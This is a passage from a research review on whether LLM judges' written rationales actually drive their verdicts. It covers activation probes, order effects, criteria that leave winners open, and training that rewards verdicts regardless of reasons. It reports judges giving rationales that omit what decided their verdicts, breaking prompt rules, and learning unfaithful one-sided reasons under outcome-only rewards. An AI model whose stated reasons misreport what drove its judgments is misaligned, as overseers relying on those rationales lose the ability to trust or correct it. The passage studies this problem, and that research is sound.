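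The evidence that a judge uses information in its activations is stronger for length and position than for quality. When the researchers removed the direction in the activations that represented length, a measure of length bias fell from 0.41 to −0.11. Disabling a few attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens, reduced position bias by 33% to 54%, while disabling random heads reduced it by about 3%. If removing some information also removes a bias, the judge was probably relying on that information. However, removing the length direction didn't improve the judge's agreement with people. Mukherjee and Sitaram also report that 82% of the biased effect was "indirect", meaning it passed through other components of the network, not through a written rationale.

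Preferences read from a judge's activations can also provide training data without any written reasons. In one experiment, the researchers labeled LLMBar pairs with either a judge's verdicts or a probe's predictions and trained a small model on each set. On held-out pairs, the model trained on verdicts scored 46.3% and the model trained on probe labels scored 78.7%, close to the 82.5% reached with human labels. On another benchmark, the gains were at most about three points. Fitting the probe requires human labels, so a self-judging model couldn't do this entirely on its own.

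### How deep in the network the verdict forms

Mukherjee and Sitaram patched activations in 41 judges at ten depths, using 8 to 12 pairs of answers for each judge. They recorded the shallowest depth at which the patch changed the verdict for most pairs. The median was 0.58, on a scale from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last. They also tried to read the verdict at each layer by applying the model's own output step to the activations there. The verdict first became readable at a median depth of 0.91. In 34 of 39 judges, patching changed the verdict at a shallower layer than the first readable one. The middle layers apparently hold information that later layers can use but that isn't yet in the form of an output.

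The 58% figure is the depth in the network at which patching first worked during the computation of a single token, the verdict. It does not measure how far through their reasoning the judges decided, or whether they decided before it. Even a judge that based its verdict entirely on its rationale would have such a depth, because the network would still need several layers to gather the information from the rationale.

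To test whether the rationale affects the score, an experimenter would have to patch the activations at the rationale's words, using activations from a run in which one of those words was changed, such as "clear" to "vague", and the answer stayed the same. If the score changed, that word would have influenced it. None of the activation studies discussed here did this with a judge.

When a judge scored one answer against a rubric, as in the original self-rewarding loop, the verdict formed later, at a depth of 0.9 to 1.0. The probes also gave no clear advantage on two sets of human-scored answers in Indian languages. This is only weak evidence that judges have no hidden preferences in this format, because the judges' own scores had almost no correlation with the human scores (−0.006 and 0.013). These judges may have had little ability to tell which answers were good.

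### Predicting whether a verdict depends on the order

Activations can also contain information about how fragile a verdict is. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) had four small judges compare 534 pairs of JudgeBench answers in both orders. Each judge wrote brief reasoning, then a confidence score, then a verdict. Swapping the answers changed which one the judge preferred in 31.5% to 50.4% of pairs, depending on the judge. Repeating the same order changed no verdicts in a sample of 100 pairs, so random variation doesn't explain the changes.

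The researchers trained probes to predict these changes using only activations recorded just before the judge gave its verdict on the original order. The probes scored between 0.621 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.850 for Qwen3-8B, where 0.5 again means a guess. They beat a predictor that combined the judge's stated confidence, its choice, the probabilities of the two verdicts and the answers' lengths. Without retraining, they scored 0.685 to 0.853 on a second benchmark.

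Since the recordings come after the written reasoning, they can't show that the judge favoured an answer before writing it. The order of the answers may have affected the verdict through that reasoning or directly. Shaik and colleagues don't claim that the judges use the information their probes found. The judges were right on 47% to 51% of the pairs where the verdict changed, compared with 60% to 69% of the others, so the probes may partly detect how difficult a pair is.

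The original self-rewarding loop avoids order effects by scoring answers separately. The later version compares reasoning steps in pairs, so the order in which the judge sees them could affect its choice. A probe of this kind might help identify training pairs that depend on that order, which a rationale praising the winning step wouldn't reveal.

### When the first token is a verdict

A developer can read a judge's verdict from the first token alone, as in the older method of comparing the probabilities of "A" and "B". If the judge then writes an explanation and ends with a different verdict, the reasoning did not necessarily cause the change.

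*The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) compared the first-token verdict with the verdict after writing in five small judges with hidden reasoning switched off. The prompt asked for exactly one character, but the judges sometimes started with an explanation anyway. In 924 cases, all involving Qwen3 models, the judge would not have started with a verdict in at least one order of the answers. Swapping the answers changed the first-token verdict in 89.7% of these cases, but changed the verdict after writing in only 47.5%.

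The judge had no initial preference for reasoning to overturn, even though reasoning appears to have corrected much of the position bias. The researchers got the first-token verdicts by comparing two tokens that the judge wasn't going to produce, because it was about to write something else. In 827 of the 829 cases where the first-token verdict changed, it had favored whichever answer came first, in both orders.

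When a judge did start with a verdict, its final verdict was usually the same.

| Judge | Responses with a clear final verdict | Final verdict differed from the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 271 | 15 (5.5%) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 257 | 14 (5.4%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 285 | 8 (2.8%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 300 | 0 |

In the 37 exceptions, the judge opened with one letter, then argued that the other answer followed the instruction better, and its final verdict agreed with the argument. We would expect this if the argument had changed the outcome, but the judge may also have leaned towards that answer from the start, and the opening letter may have been a poor guess. An experimenter could check by keeping the opening letter, replacing the argument, and seeing whether the final verdict changed.

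The low rates in the table don't show that reasoning rarely matters. A judge that followed the prompt would have stopped after one character, with no reasoning that could change its answer, and Villuri and colleagues don't report how many responses stopped there. A judge that continued might also have produced reasoning that supported its opening letter because that letter was already part of its input.

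### When the verdict follows the reasoning

Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, looked at the probabilities of judges' verdicts on whether evidence supported a claim, refuted it, was insufficient or was conflicting. The judges wrote one to three sentences of reasoning before each verdict, the same order used in the self-rewarding loop.

For one model, gpt-oss-120b, Xu recorded the probability of the verdict in 279 responses. The median was 1.000 and the minimum 0.99998. In 57 cases the model picked a side although the dataset labeled the evidence as conflicting, and "conflicting" was never among the twenty most likely tokens. Xu concludes that the model had already reached its verdict in the prose and that the verdict token only repeated it.

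The probabilities show that the verdict was fixed by the last step, but not when it became fixed. A model whose verdict was fixed before it wrote anything would also give that verdict a probability near 1. gpt-oss-120b is also a reasoning model, so some of the decision may have happened in hidden reasoning, although Xu disabled or minimized this where the service allowed it.

The near-certainty is also weak evidence that the verdict was stable. The same model, given the same prompt on a different hosting service, gave a different verdict on 62 of 279 claims. If the final step only copied what came before it, these differences must have arisen earlier.

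Xu also tested whether listing the evidence changed the verdict. Each judge first listed the evidence for and against a claim. In a separate call, it received the claim, the evidence and its own list, and gave a verdict. The table covers claims whose evidence the dataset labels as conflicting.

| Judge | Picked a side without a list | Picked a side with its list | Had listed opposing evidence when it picked a side |
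|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 18.0% | 18 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.2% | 22.1% | 23 of 33 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.3% | 38.9% | 27 of 58 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.6% | 25.0% | 13 of 37 |

The list clearly reduced one-sided verdicts for the first three judges. The instructions for the verdict stayed the same, so the judges' own text must have had some influence. For GPT-5.6 Terra, part of the change was a general shift towards "conflicting", which it also wrongly gave as its verdict on 20% of one-sided claims, up from 9%. Yet GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 had listed opposing evidence in about two-thirds of the cases where they still picked a side, so a consideration can appear in a judge's own text without deciding the verdict.

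Some of those verdicts may have been reasonable. Two people applied the same written guidelines to 20 of the claims, and there was no claim for which both said the conflict should stand. A judge may also detect opposing evidence and rightly give it little weight.

### An early leaning and a late commitment

The evidence of early leanings seems to conflict with Xu's conclusion that the judge commits itself in the prose. Both can be true if the judge leans towards a verdict before it writes, the prose settles the matter, and the verdict token copies the result. For a request $x$, an answer $y$, a rationale $r$ and a score $s$, the probability of the score before the judge writes anything is

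$$P(s \mid x, y) = \sum_r P(r \mid x, y)\, P(s \mid x, y, r)$$

where the sum covers every rationale the judge might write. Suppose that 70% of the rationales a judge might write about basil answer B lead to a 3 and 30% lead to a 4. A probe might then detect a leaning towards 3 before the rationale starts. But if the judge happens to write that the watering advice is complete, the probability of a 4 might rise to 0.9999. The early probe would have found a real leaning, and the last token would still be almost certain.

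A judge that would give B a 3 whatever it wrote could produce the same two observations. Repeated runs could distinguish these cases. When the input and settings are identical, two runs differ only in the tokens the model sampled. If B gets a 3 in one run and a 4 in another, and the final token had a probability close to 1 both times, then the earlier text must have made the difference. That would rule out the possibility that B's scores of 3, 4 and 3 differed only because of how the last token was sampled. It still wouldn't show that the stated reasons mattered, because the judge might have written "a solid 4" in its first sentence and justified the score afterwards.

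The evidence for each stage comes from different models. Cox and colleagues found early leanings in small models answering yes-or-no questions, and showed that replacing the models' reasoning could overturn those leanings. Xu found near-certain verdicts in a much larger model that was checking facts. None of these studies followed one judge from its first leaning to its verdict or had a judge score its own answers.

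Newer models may rely less on their written reasons. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models whose initial training makes them better at predicting text also reason better without writing anything down. Experiments on older judges may therefore overstate how much a current judge's verdict depends on its written reasons, and researchers would need to repeat them on current models to find out.

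## Whether the criteria a judge names account for its verdicts

Judges often name the criteria behind a verdict, such as accuracy or clarity, and a reader can check whether those criteria lead to that verdict. If they don't, something missing from the rationale helped determine the verdict. This check is simpler than activation studies, which require access to the model's weights, and label experiments, which require someone to plant a cue, because it uses only what the judge writes.

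### Scores on separate criteria

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, ran an early version of this check on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares models' answers with those of a fixed baseline model. They asked the judge for an overall preference and a preference on each of five criteria, and let it decide how much each criterion mattered. They correlated the models' scores on each criterion with their overall scores. These are the averages for four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

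| Criterion | Correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Feuer and colleagues infer from correlations that judges give some criteria great weight and nearly ignore others, but a correlation doesn't measure how much a criterion influences the verdict. A model that writes well often gives accurate and complete answers too, so a judge that ranked only on accuracy would still produce a high correlation between style and overall preference. Most models also had nearly identical safety scores, so safety could hardly have changed their ranking however heavily the judge weighted it. The correlation of 0.999 between style and overall preference is also suspiciously high. The judge may have made one overall judgment and reported it as both, in which case the style score would be a result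 of the verdict and not a reason for it.

In a second experiment, the researchers altered one model's answers and had them scored again. Rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone lowered the score by 96% and compressing them lowered it by 63%, but changing one important fact in each answer lowered it by only 13%. This is better evidence that tone affected the verdict, because the researchers changed the tone themselves. The evidence that the judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave little weight to correctness is weaker, because the sarcasm ran through the whole answer while the error was a single fact that the judge may have failed to detect.

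### When the criteria leave the winner open

A judge that scores every criterion correctly may still lack the information to choose a winner. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a question about how to get to campus. Answer A suggests walking or taking the bus and mentions that walking is free. Answer B briefly recommends one option. The table shows which answer meets each criterion, and two ways of weighting the criteria.

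| Criterion | Met by | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | A | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | A | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | B | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | B | 0.15 | 0.35 |

A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 with the first weighting, B wins by the same margin with the second, and equal weights would produce a tie. If the instructions allow all three weightings, a reader who knows each answer's score on every criterion still can't tell which answer the judge should prefer.

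More generally, let $x_k$ be A's score minus B's on criterion $k$, let $w_k$ be the weight of that criterion, and let $\mathcal{W}$ be the set of weightings that the instructions permit. The criteria establish A as the winner only if

$$\min_{w \in \mathcal{W}} \sum_k w_k x_k > 0$$

and they establish B as the winner only if the corresponding maximum is below zero. In the campus example the sum can be anything from −0.40 to 0.40, so the criteria establish neither. If A did at least as well as B on every criterion and better on one, A would win under any weighting that gave every criterion some weight. The criteria alone would then be enough.

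When the named criteria conflict, the judge needs a further premise, such as "cost matters more than brevity". Pan and colleagues call it "silent value completion" when the judge picks a winner without stating such a premise. They apply the term to the written verdict and don't claim that it describes the judge's internal reasoning.

### How often judges leave out the premise

Pan and colleagues built a benchmark to count such cases, using simple tasks, such as addition and unit conversion, and five criteria that a program can check. In the first test, the judges saw only a list showing which answer was better on each criterion, not the answers themselves. The prompt told them to declare a comparison undecided whenever the criteria conflicted, and forbade them to use weights, priorities or majority votes.

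Six open models with reasoning switched off got every clear case right, but they picked a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts. GLM-4-9B, the judge with the highest rate, often followed the order of the answers. In 766 pairs, it picked a different winner when the researchers swapped the two answers. Across the six judges, 577 choices stayed the same after the swap, and all of them favored the answer that was better on more criteria. The judges were acting as if they had counted criteria, which the prompt forbade. Three open models with reasoning switched on broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 trials.

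A second test is closer to ordinary judging. GPT-6.1 Sol read the answers themselves, compared them on each criterion and gave an overall assessment. The prompt gave no rule for handling conflicts, and the judge could explain its choice or declare the comparison undecided. The test covered 200 conflicts, each presented in both orders.

| What the judge did | Trials |
|---|---|
| Picked no winner | 224 |
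| Picked a winner and stated a premise | 52 |
| Picked a winner without stating a premise | 119 |
| Picked a winner, with ambiguous wording | 5 |

The judge left out the premise in 119 trials, which is 29.8% of all trials and about two-thirds of those where it picked a winner. In 52 of the 119, it wrote only the comparisons and the verdict. In the other 67, it described how the answers did on the criteria or stated an overall preference, but didn't explain why one answer's advantages counted for more.

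A reader could have guessed much of what was missing, because the judge picked the answer that led on more criteria in all 166 cases where there was such an answer and the judge picked a winner. But counting criteria doesn't explain why the judge picked a winner in some conflicts and not in others. When one answer led by two criteria to one, the judge picked a winner 66% of the time. For 30 pairs, it picked a winner when the answers were in one order but not the other, though chance may explain some of these cases because each trial ran only once.

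Another test used real answers that people had compared on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. In 31 cases, GPT-6.1 Sol reported the same conflict between these criteria under two different prompts. It picked a winner in 30 of those cases when the prompt had no rule for conflicts, and in none when the prompt told it to leave conflicts undecided. Its reported comparisons on the criteria were the same under both prompts, so they can't have determined the verdicts on their own.

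The judge also stated a premise more often for these answers, doing so in 29 of the 36 trials where it picked a winner despite reporting a conflict. The 29.8% figure may therefore be too high for everyday judging, since there is little to explain about an addition problem. Human judges' criteria don't always settle their verdicts either. For 23 pairs, four people agreed on which answer was better on each criterion and that the criteria conflicted, but in seven of those pairs, some of them still preferred opposite answers overall.

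### Incomplete reasons can still drive a verdict

The stated criteria can influence a verdict even when the explanation is missing a premise. Suppose a judge calculates its campus scores from its own written list of which criteria each answer meets. If an experimenter edited the list so that A no longer met the cost criterion, A's score would fall by 0.15 to 0.35, depending on the weighting. The list would drive the score, but it couldn't account for the winner because it omits the weights.

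Conversely, criteria can account for a verdict perfectly without having played any part in producing it. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol the pairs on which four people had found the same conflict and told it to leave conflicts undecided. It still picked a winner in 16 of 45 trials. This didn't break the rule, because each time its own comparisons rated the winner at least equal on every criterion. The model may have disagreed with the people about how the answers compared on the criteria, or it may have preferred one answer from the start and scored the criteria to match.

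If judges bend their criteria to fit a verdict, asking for the criteria without a verdict should make their comparisons match people's more often. On a separate set of answers, GPT-6.1 Sol's comparisons matched people's 52.2% of the time without a verdict and 51.7% with one, weighting each type of comparison equally. Such a small difference counts slightly against that explanation, but a judge could form an overall preference without being asked for one, and its comparisons could follow that preference in both conditions.

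### The points in the self-rewarding prompt

The additive prompt in the original self-rewarding loop makes each criterion worth one point, which gives it the rule the campus example lacks. If the rationale listed the points for each criterion, a reader could check that they added up to the score. But Yuan and colleagues ask the model only to "briefly justify your total score" and then give the total. The prompt's last line mentions attributing points systematically, but nothing requires the rationale to list them.

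Suppose the model writes that basil answer B "covers light and watering clearly but leaves out drainage". This rationale fits a score of 3 if the model withholds the fourth point because the answer isn't comprehensive, and a score of 4 if it regards the omission as slight. It therefore can't explain why B got 3 in one evaluation and 4 in another. The model may also treat the same omission as slight in answer B and serious in answer C. Since it scores them separately, neither rationale would reveal the inconsistency.

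The wording of the criteria is also a problem. The second point is for an answer that addresses a substantial part of the question but doesn't completely resolve it, and the fourth is for one that addresses the question comprehensively. Taken literally, no answer can earn both, so a perfect answer would get 4. The model presumably has to treat the criteria as levels, so that an answer that reaches one level also gets the points for those below it. On that reading, the score is the highest level reached, and the five points aren't separate findings.

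Listing the points doesn't guarantee the right total either. In one evaluation in *Skill-Mix* (2023), LLaMA-2-70B-Chat awarded points that added up to 4 but reported a total of 3. Such mistakes were common enough that the researchers added the points with a short program. The self-rewarding loop started from a model of the same family and size.

In many newer systems, as *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) describes, a model answers yes or no for each criterion separately, and a formula combines the answers into a total, usually with equal weights. The criteria then account for the total by construction, but the total may not be sensible. In an example from *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), a wrong answer about the capital of France scores higher than the right one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. It also remains unclear whether a model's stated reasons drive each yes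 or no, since the model could decide first and justify its answer afterwards.

In the original loop, researchers could ask the model to list its points, change one point and its supporting comment, and see whether the total changed.

### Whether a named factor changes the verdict

A stated reason should also help a reader predict what would change the verdict. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models' own decisions, using five models in eight configurations. One of its two tasks resembles the scoring step in the self-rewarding loop. The model rated the risk of a single text from 1 to 5 and named three factors as the main influences on its rating. Each text combined a harmless request with three or four risky passages, such as a request for illegal advice or an attempt to get around a model's safety rules.

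The researchers deleted one risky passage at a time and recorded how often the rating changed. They also kept one risky passage at a time while deleting the others, and recorded how often the rating stayed the same. The order in which a model listed its three factors had an average correlation of 0.43 with the first measure and 0.58 with the second, where 1 is perfect agreement. A factor that the model hadn't named had more effect than the weakest factor it had named in 25.8% of cases on the first measure and 8.9% on the second.

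These rates are low partly because each text had at most one risky passage for the model to leave out. Both rates were higher, at about 58%, in the other task, where the models matched clients to financial advisers using 18 facts about each client. More reasoning seemed to help on the second measure, as GPT-5.4's rate on the adviser task fell from 76% without reasoning to 40% at the highest reasoning effort. These experiments changed the input and not the rationale, so they test whether the models' reports are accurate, not whether the reports influence the verdicts.

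A judge can also fail to respond to a criterion named in its instructions. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked seven judges whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence, before and after editing the material. Some edits changed only the wording, while others changed the correct verdict, for example by turning a claim about one river basin into a claim about all basins. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the wording edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that changed the correct verdict. The researchers got these verdicts by applying a cutoff to graded scores, so a judge may sometimes have changed its score by too little to change the verdict.

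As the label experiments suggested, a judge can mention a feature without using it. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), judges compared complete answers with and without source citations. GPT-5.5 preferred the version with citations in 371 of 400 comparisons, while DeepSeek preferred it in 4 and called 395 ties. A judge that calls a tie may still have noticed the citations.

### True reasons that don't predict what would help

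Deleting a factor may have no effect because another factor is enough to produce the same decision. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) studies this problem in explanations of denied requests. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the limit and also owned a suitable home. Either fact was enough for a denial. A model correctly explained that the family's assets were too high. But if the family brought its assets under the limit and applied again, it would be denied because of the home.

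When several reasons each justify a denial, an explanation can help the applicant reverse it only if it cites at least one changeable fact from each reason. Naming a single reason is enough only if that reason shares a changeable fact with every other. Arunkumar collected explanations from 20 models and used the written rules to calculate whether changing the cited facts could reverse the decision. In cases with several reasons, 17,859 explanations gave at least one complete and true reason. For 37% of these, changing the cited facts could not have reversed the denial.

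Three of the 20 models then judged a sample of 2,800 explanations. They rated whether the stated reasons were correct and, separately, whether changing the named facts would get the request approved. The last two columns show how well each rating separated explanations that could work from those that couldn't, where 0.5 is again no better than guessing.

| Judge | Explanations rated correct | Separation by correctness rating | Separation by outcome rating |
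|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The correctness ratings were almost useless for this purpose, but two of the judges did very well when asked about the outcome directly. So the problem was mostly the question they were asked, at least for the stronger judges. Similarly, someone who finds a self-judging model's rationales correct may have learned little about what would change its scores.

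Fixed rules made the decisions in this study and the models only explained them, so the study provides no direct evidence about whether a model's reasons drive its own verdicts. But the same problem could arise in self-judging. Suppose basil answer D gets a 2 because it recommends daily watering, but is so short that it would have gotten a 2 anyway. A rationale that mentions only the watering would be accurate but incomplete. An experimenter who corrected only the watering advice would find that the score didn't rise, and might wrongly conclude that the model had made up its reason.

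When Arunkumar added a sentence asking for every rule behind the denial, the share of explanations that could work rose by 14 to 61 percentage points in the 14 open models that had scored below 90%. The self-rewarding prompt instead limits the rationale to 100 words.

### Judging importance from the text

Readers might still hope to tell which parts of a rationale mattered by reading it closely. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* tested whether language models could do this with step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. The researchers measured the importance of each step by having the model continue 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it. For a step $a$ that follows the text $s$,

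$$\text{importance} = P(\text{same final answer} \mid s, a) - P(\text{same final answer} \mid s)$$

In one solution, the model wrote two similarly worded sentences about whether it had made a mistake. After the first, the probability of its eventual answer didn't change. After the second, it found a sign error, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%.

Other models tried to identify the important steps from the text. The best model without special training scored about one-ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Training on measured examples helped, especially with solutions that ended in a wrong answer, where the trained models reached roughly half of the possible score. For correct solutions, they reached only 10% to 20%. The models that wrote the solutions and those that assessed them were all fairly small, so a stronger model might identify the steps better. Important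 steps were also rare, making up about 2% of all steps in the main test.

This measure of importance is narrower than the definition of driving a score, because it compares a step with what the model would probably have written anyway. A remark that the model always makes therefore has an importance near zero. Suppose a judge always writes that daily watering rots the roots when it evaluates basil answer D, and always gives D a 2. Continuations from just before the remark would also include it and end in a 2, so the measured importance would be zero. Yet replacing the remark with praise might raise the score to 4. To detect this kind of influence, an experimenter has to remove the remark and stop the judge from writing it again, as Macar and colleagues did with models' statements about their own survival.

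## What training does to the link between reasons and verdicts

The experiments so far tested judges after training had shaped how they reason. Different training might have tied their verdicts more or less closely to their reasons. Developers often use outcome-only training to teach judges to reason before deciding. This method rewards a correct verdict regardless of the rationale.

### Rewarding only the verdict

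*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters this way. The training required pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse answer was a solution that reached the wrong result. For 17,000 ordinary requests, it was a language model's answer to a version of the request that the model had slightly altered. The judge saw the original request and both answers, wrote out its thoughts and named a winner. It earned 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one, and a stricter version of the reward required the right verdict in both orders of the answers. The content of the thoughts did not affect the reward.

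The judges improved considerably. The larger one went from 85.4% to 93.3% on RewardBench, and from 48.6% to 60.0% on JudgeBench, where a verdict counted only if it was right with the responses in both orders. Whitehouse and colleagues credit habits the judges picked up, such as listing criteria and writing their own reference answer. These habits probably helped, but a judge could also have earned the reward without them.

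The training method compares several attempts at the same evaluation. If attempt $i$ earns reward $R_i$, and the group has mean reward $\bar{R}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_R$, the attempt's advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

Training makes every token of an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a judge compares basil answers A and D four times, and A is better.

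| What the judge writes | Verdict | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| D's advice to water daily will rot the roots | A | 1 | +0.58 |
| The user wants to keep the plant indoors | A | 1 | +0.58 |
| A's longer sentences show expertise | A | 1 | +0.58 |
| D is short and easy to follow | D | 0 | −1.73 |

The useful remark about roots, the idle remark about the user and the misleading remark about sentence length all get the same credit.

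Over thousands of pairs, training can still make useful reasoning more common. If a judge is right 90% of the time when it checks the advice and 70% of the time when it doesn't, it will learn to check more often. But this happens only if checking changes some verdicts. If the judge is right 90% of the time either way, a check gets the same average reward as a stock phrase.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that judging may be unusually exposed to this problem. A judge that guesses between two answers is right half the time, whereas a faulty derivation seldom produces the right number. They compared judges' critiques with human ones and counted a critique as flawed if it differed too much. By this measure, flawed critiques accompanied 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from a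 judge with 7 billion parameters. On mathematics problems, correct answers very rarely came with invalid reasoning. The measure could, however, count a sound point as a flaw if the human critiques had not made it.

Requiring the right verdict in both answer orders makes guessing less successful, since two independent guesses are both right only a quarter of the time. But a judge can still rely on a shallow feature of the answers, such as length, because a judge that always picks the longer answer picks the same one in both orders.

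Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a judge that scores one answer at a time from 0 to 10, much as the original self-rewarding loop does. It earned the reward when it gave the better answer the higher score. The same gap remains, because the judge can score the better answer higher for any reason.

### Comparing a judge's reasons with people's

Researchers can check whether a judge's reasons get worse in training by comparing them with experts' reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts explain why they prefer one answer to another. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points and dropped general remarks that cited nothing specific. The researchers kept only examples with three to seven points.

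Each judge had to list five reasons, in order of importance, before its verdict. Another language model then rated how well each reason matched each human point, from 0 to 1. A reason could count towards only one point, so a judge couldn't cover the whole list with one sweeping remark. Write $s_{ij}$ for the match between human point $i$ and the judge's reason $j$, $\pi$ for a one-to-one pairing of points with reasons, and $H_n$ for the number of human points in example $n$. Then, over $N$ examples,

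$$\text{rationale consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\max_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi} s_{ij}}{H_n}$$

In one example, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The experts preferred the second answer and made four points: the first answer omitted the product's name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, while the second omitted the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini also chose the second answer. o3's reasons included three of the experts' points (the length, the missing name and the missing idea), so it scored 75%. o3-mini scored zero because its reasons included none of them. It gave the emoji and the mention of the limit in the second answer's heading as reasons, but did not check the first answer's length.

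The researchers tested 19 models. o3-mini chose the preferred answer about as often as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best models matched only about 40% of the reasons that human experts listed. Changing the model that did the matching hardly affected the scores. The experts' list is a more serious limitation, because a judge gets no credit for a good reason that the experts left out.

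Wang, Liu and colleagues call a right verdict with the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, that term usually refers to a model with other goals that behaves well in training to avoid being changed. These experiments don't concern such goals. o3-mini's list was poor, but there is no sign of deception.

### Adding reasons to the reward

The same researchers then trained judges with a reward that multiplies a score for the reasons by a score for the verdict. Let $V$ be 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one, let $H$ be the number of human points, and let $P_k$ be the share of the judge's first $k$ reasons that match a human point. The reward is

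$$R = \left(\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{matched}} P_k\right) \times V$$

If the experts made three points and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them, the score for the reasons is $(1 + 2/3)/3$, or about 0.56. It would be about 0.67 if the two matching reasons came first. If the verdict is wrong, the judge scores zero, however good its reasons are.

| | Before training | After outcome-only training | After training with the multiplied reward |
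|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, general requests | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
| Reasons that cite specific evidence | 93.6% | 45.4% | 98.7% |
| Reasons that praise one answer without comparing | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

Outcome-only training made the reasons worse by every measure in the table. Wang, Liu and colleagues take the rise in one-sided praise as a sign that the judge often picks a winner first and then praises it. Alternatively, the judge may compare the answers in the longer reasoning before its list, then write the list carelessly because training doesn't reward it. In both cases, the visible reasons would be a poor guide to the verdict.

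During training, the two kinds of judge earned almost the same reward for correct verdicts, so the outcome-only judge didn't need good visible reasons to reach them. The gap was wider on harder tests. The larger of two Qwen3 models scored 82.0% on JudgeBench when trained with the multiplied reward and 75.7% with outcome-only training. Better reasons may have produced better verdicts, but the human points also gave the judge much more information about each pair than a single label does.

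Outcome-only training doesn't always do this damage. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the share of correct verdicts whose rationale missed the decisive point in a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, outcome-only training raised this share from 40.0% to 46.9% in a 14-billion-parameter judge but lowered it from 45.8% to 44.6% in an 8-billion-parameter one. When they rewarded a correct verdict only if its rationale also matched the reference, the share fell to 29.2% in the larger judge and 34.6% in the smaller.

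They also found two judges with nearly equal accuracy but different rationales. Qwen3-14B's rationales missed the decisive point in 40.0% of its correct verdicts, and RRM-32B's did so in 59.0%. A model trained on Qwen3-14B's verdicts kept improving, while one trained on RRM-32B's verdicts collapsed in quality even as its reward rose. RRM-32B's bad rationales could be a warning sign of this collapse without causing it. If RRM-32B responds directly to shallow features, as the invented Judge D responded to padding, its rationales may just reflect those features.

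The best evidence that training can separate reasons from verdicts comes from a comparison of reward formulas. Wang, Liu and colleagues also tried adding the two scores, with a weight of 0.8 on the reasons and 0.2 on the verdict. The resulting judge's rationale contradicted its own verdict in 16.5% of cases, compared with 7.8% when only the reasons counted and 0.9% with the multiplied reward. In the contradictory cases, at least, the verdict didn't follow from the listed reasons. Yet the judge trained with added scores was slightly the most accurate of the three for which they report accuracy. It averaged 85.5% over two benchmarks, compared with 84.6% for the multiplied reward and 80.3% for outcome-only training.

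A contradiction rate of 0.9% doesn't show that the reasons drive the verdicts, because a rationale invented to support a verdict would also agree with it. For example, a judge could pick the winner by length and separately learn to predict what an expert would write about that winner. It would earn the full reward whenever length favored the better answer, but deleting or reversing its reasons wouldn't change its verdicts.

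The multiplied reward can't favor a judge whose verdicts depend on its rationales, because the reward depends only on what the judge writes without intervention. Suppose two judges always write the same rationales and verdicts, but only one would change its verdict if someone replaced its rationale. Both earn the same reward on every example.

### Human critiques and reconstructed ones

People rarely write down why they prefer an answer, so most preference data contains only the choice. Wang, Wang and colleagues gave their judges extra reward for matching a human critique, but only when the verdict was right. To cover data without critiques, they trained another model to predict that reward.

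They had first asked language models directly whether a critique was correct. On 49 critiques they had checked by hand, GPT-5-mini was right 49% of the time. When it instead compared each critique's main points with those in a human critique, it was right 86% of the time. The sample is small, but it suggests that a plausible critique is hard to tell from a sound one without a reference critique.

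*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 12,000 examples with human critiques to help train judges on another 48,000 that have only a preferred answer. One model learns to write a checklist of points that a good critique should cover, and another marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. On seven benchmarks, the resulting judges did better than judges trained only on outcomes or with either of two earlier kinds of critique training.

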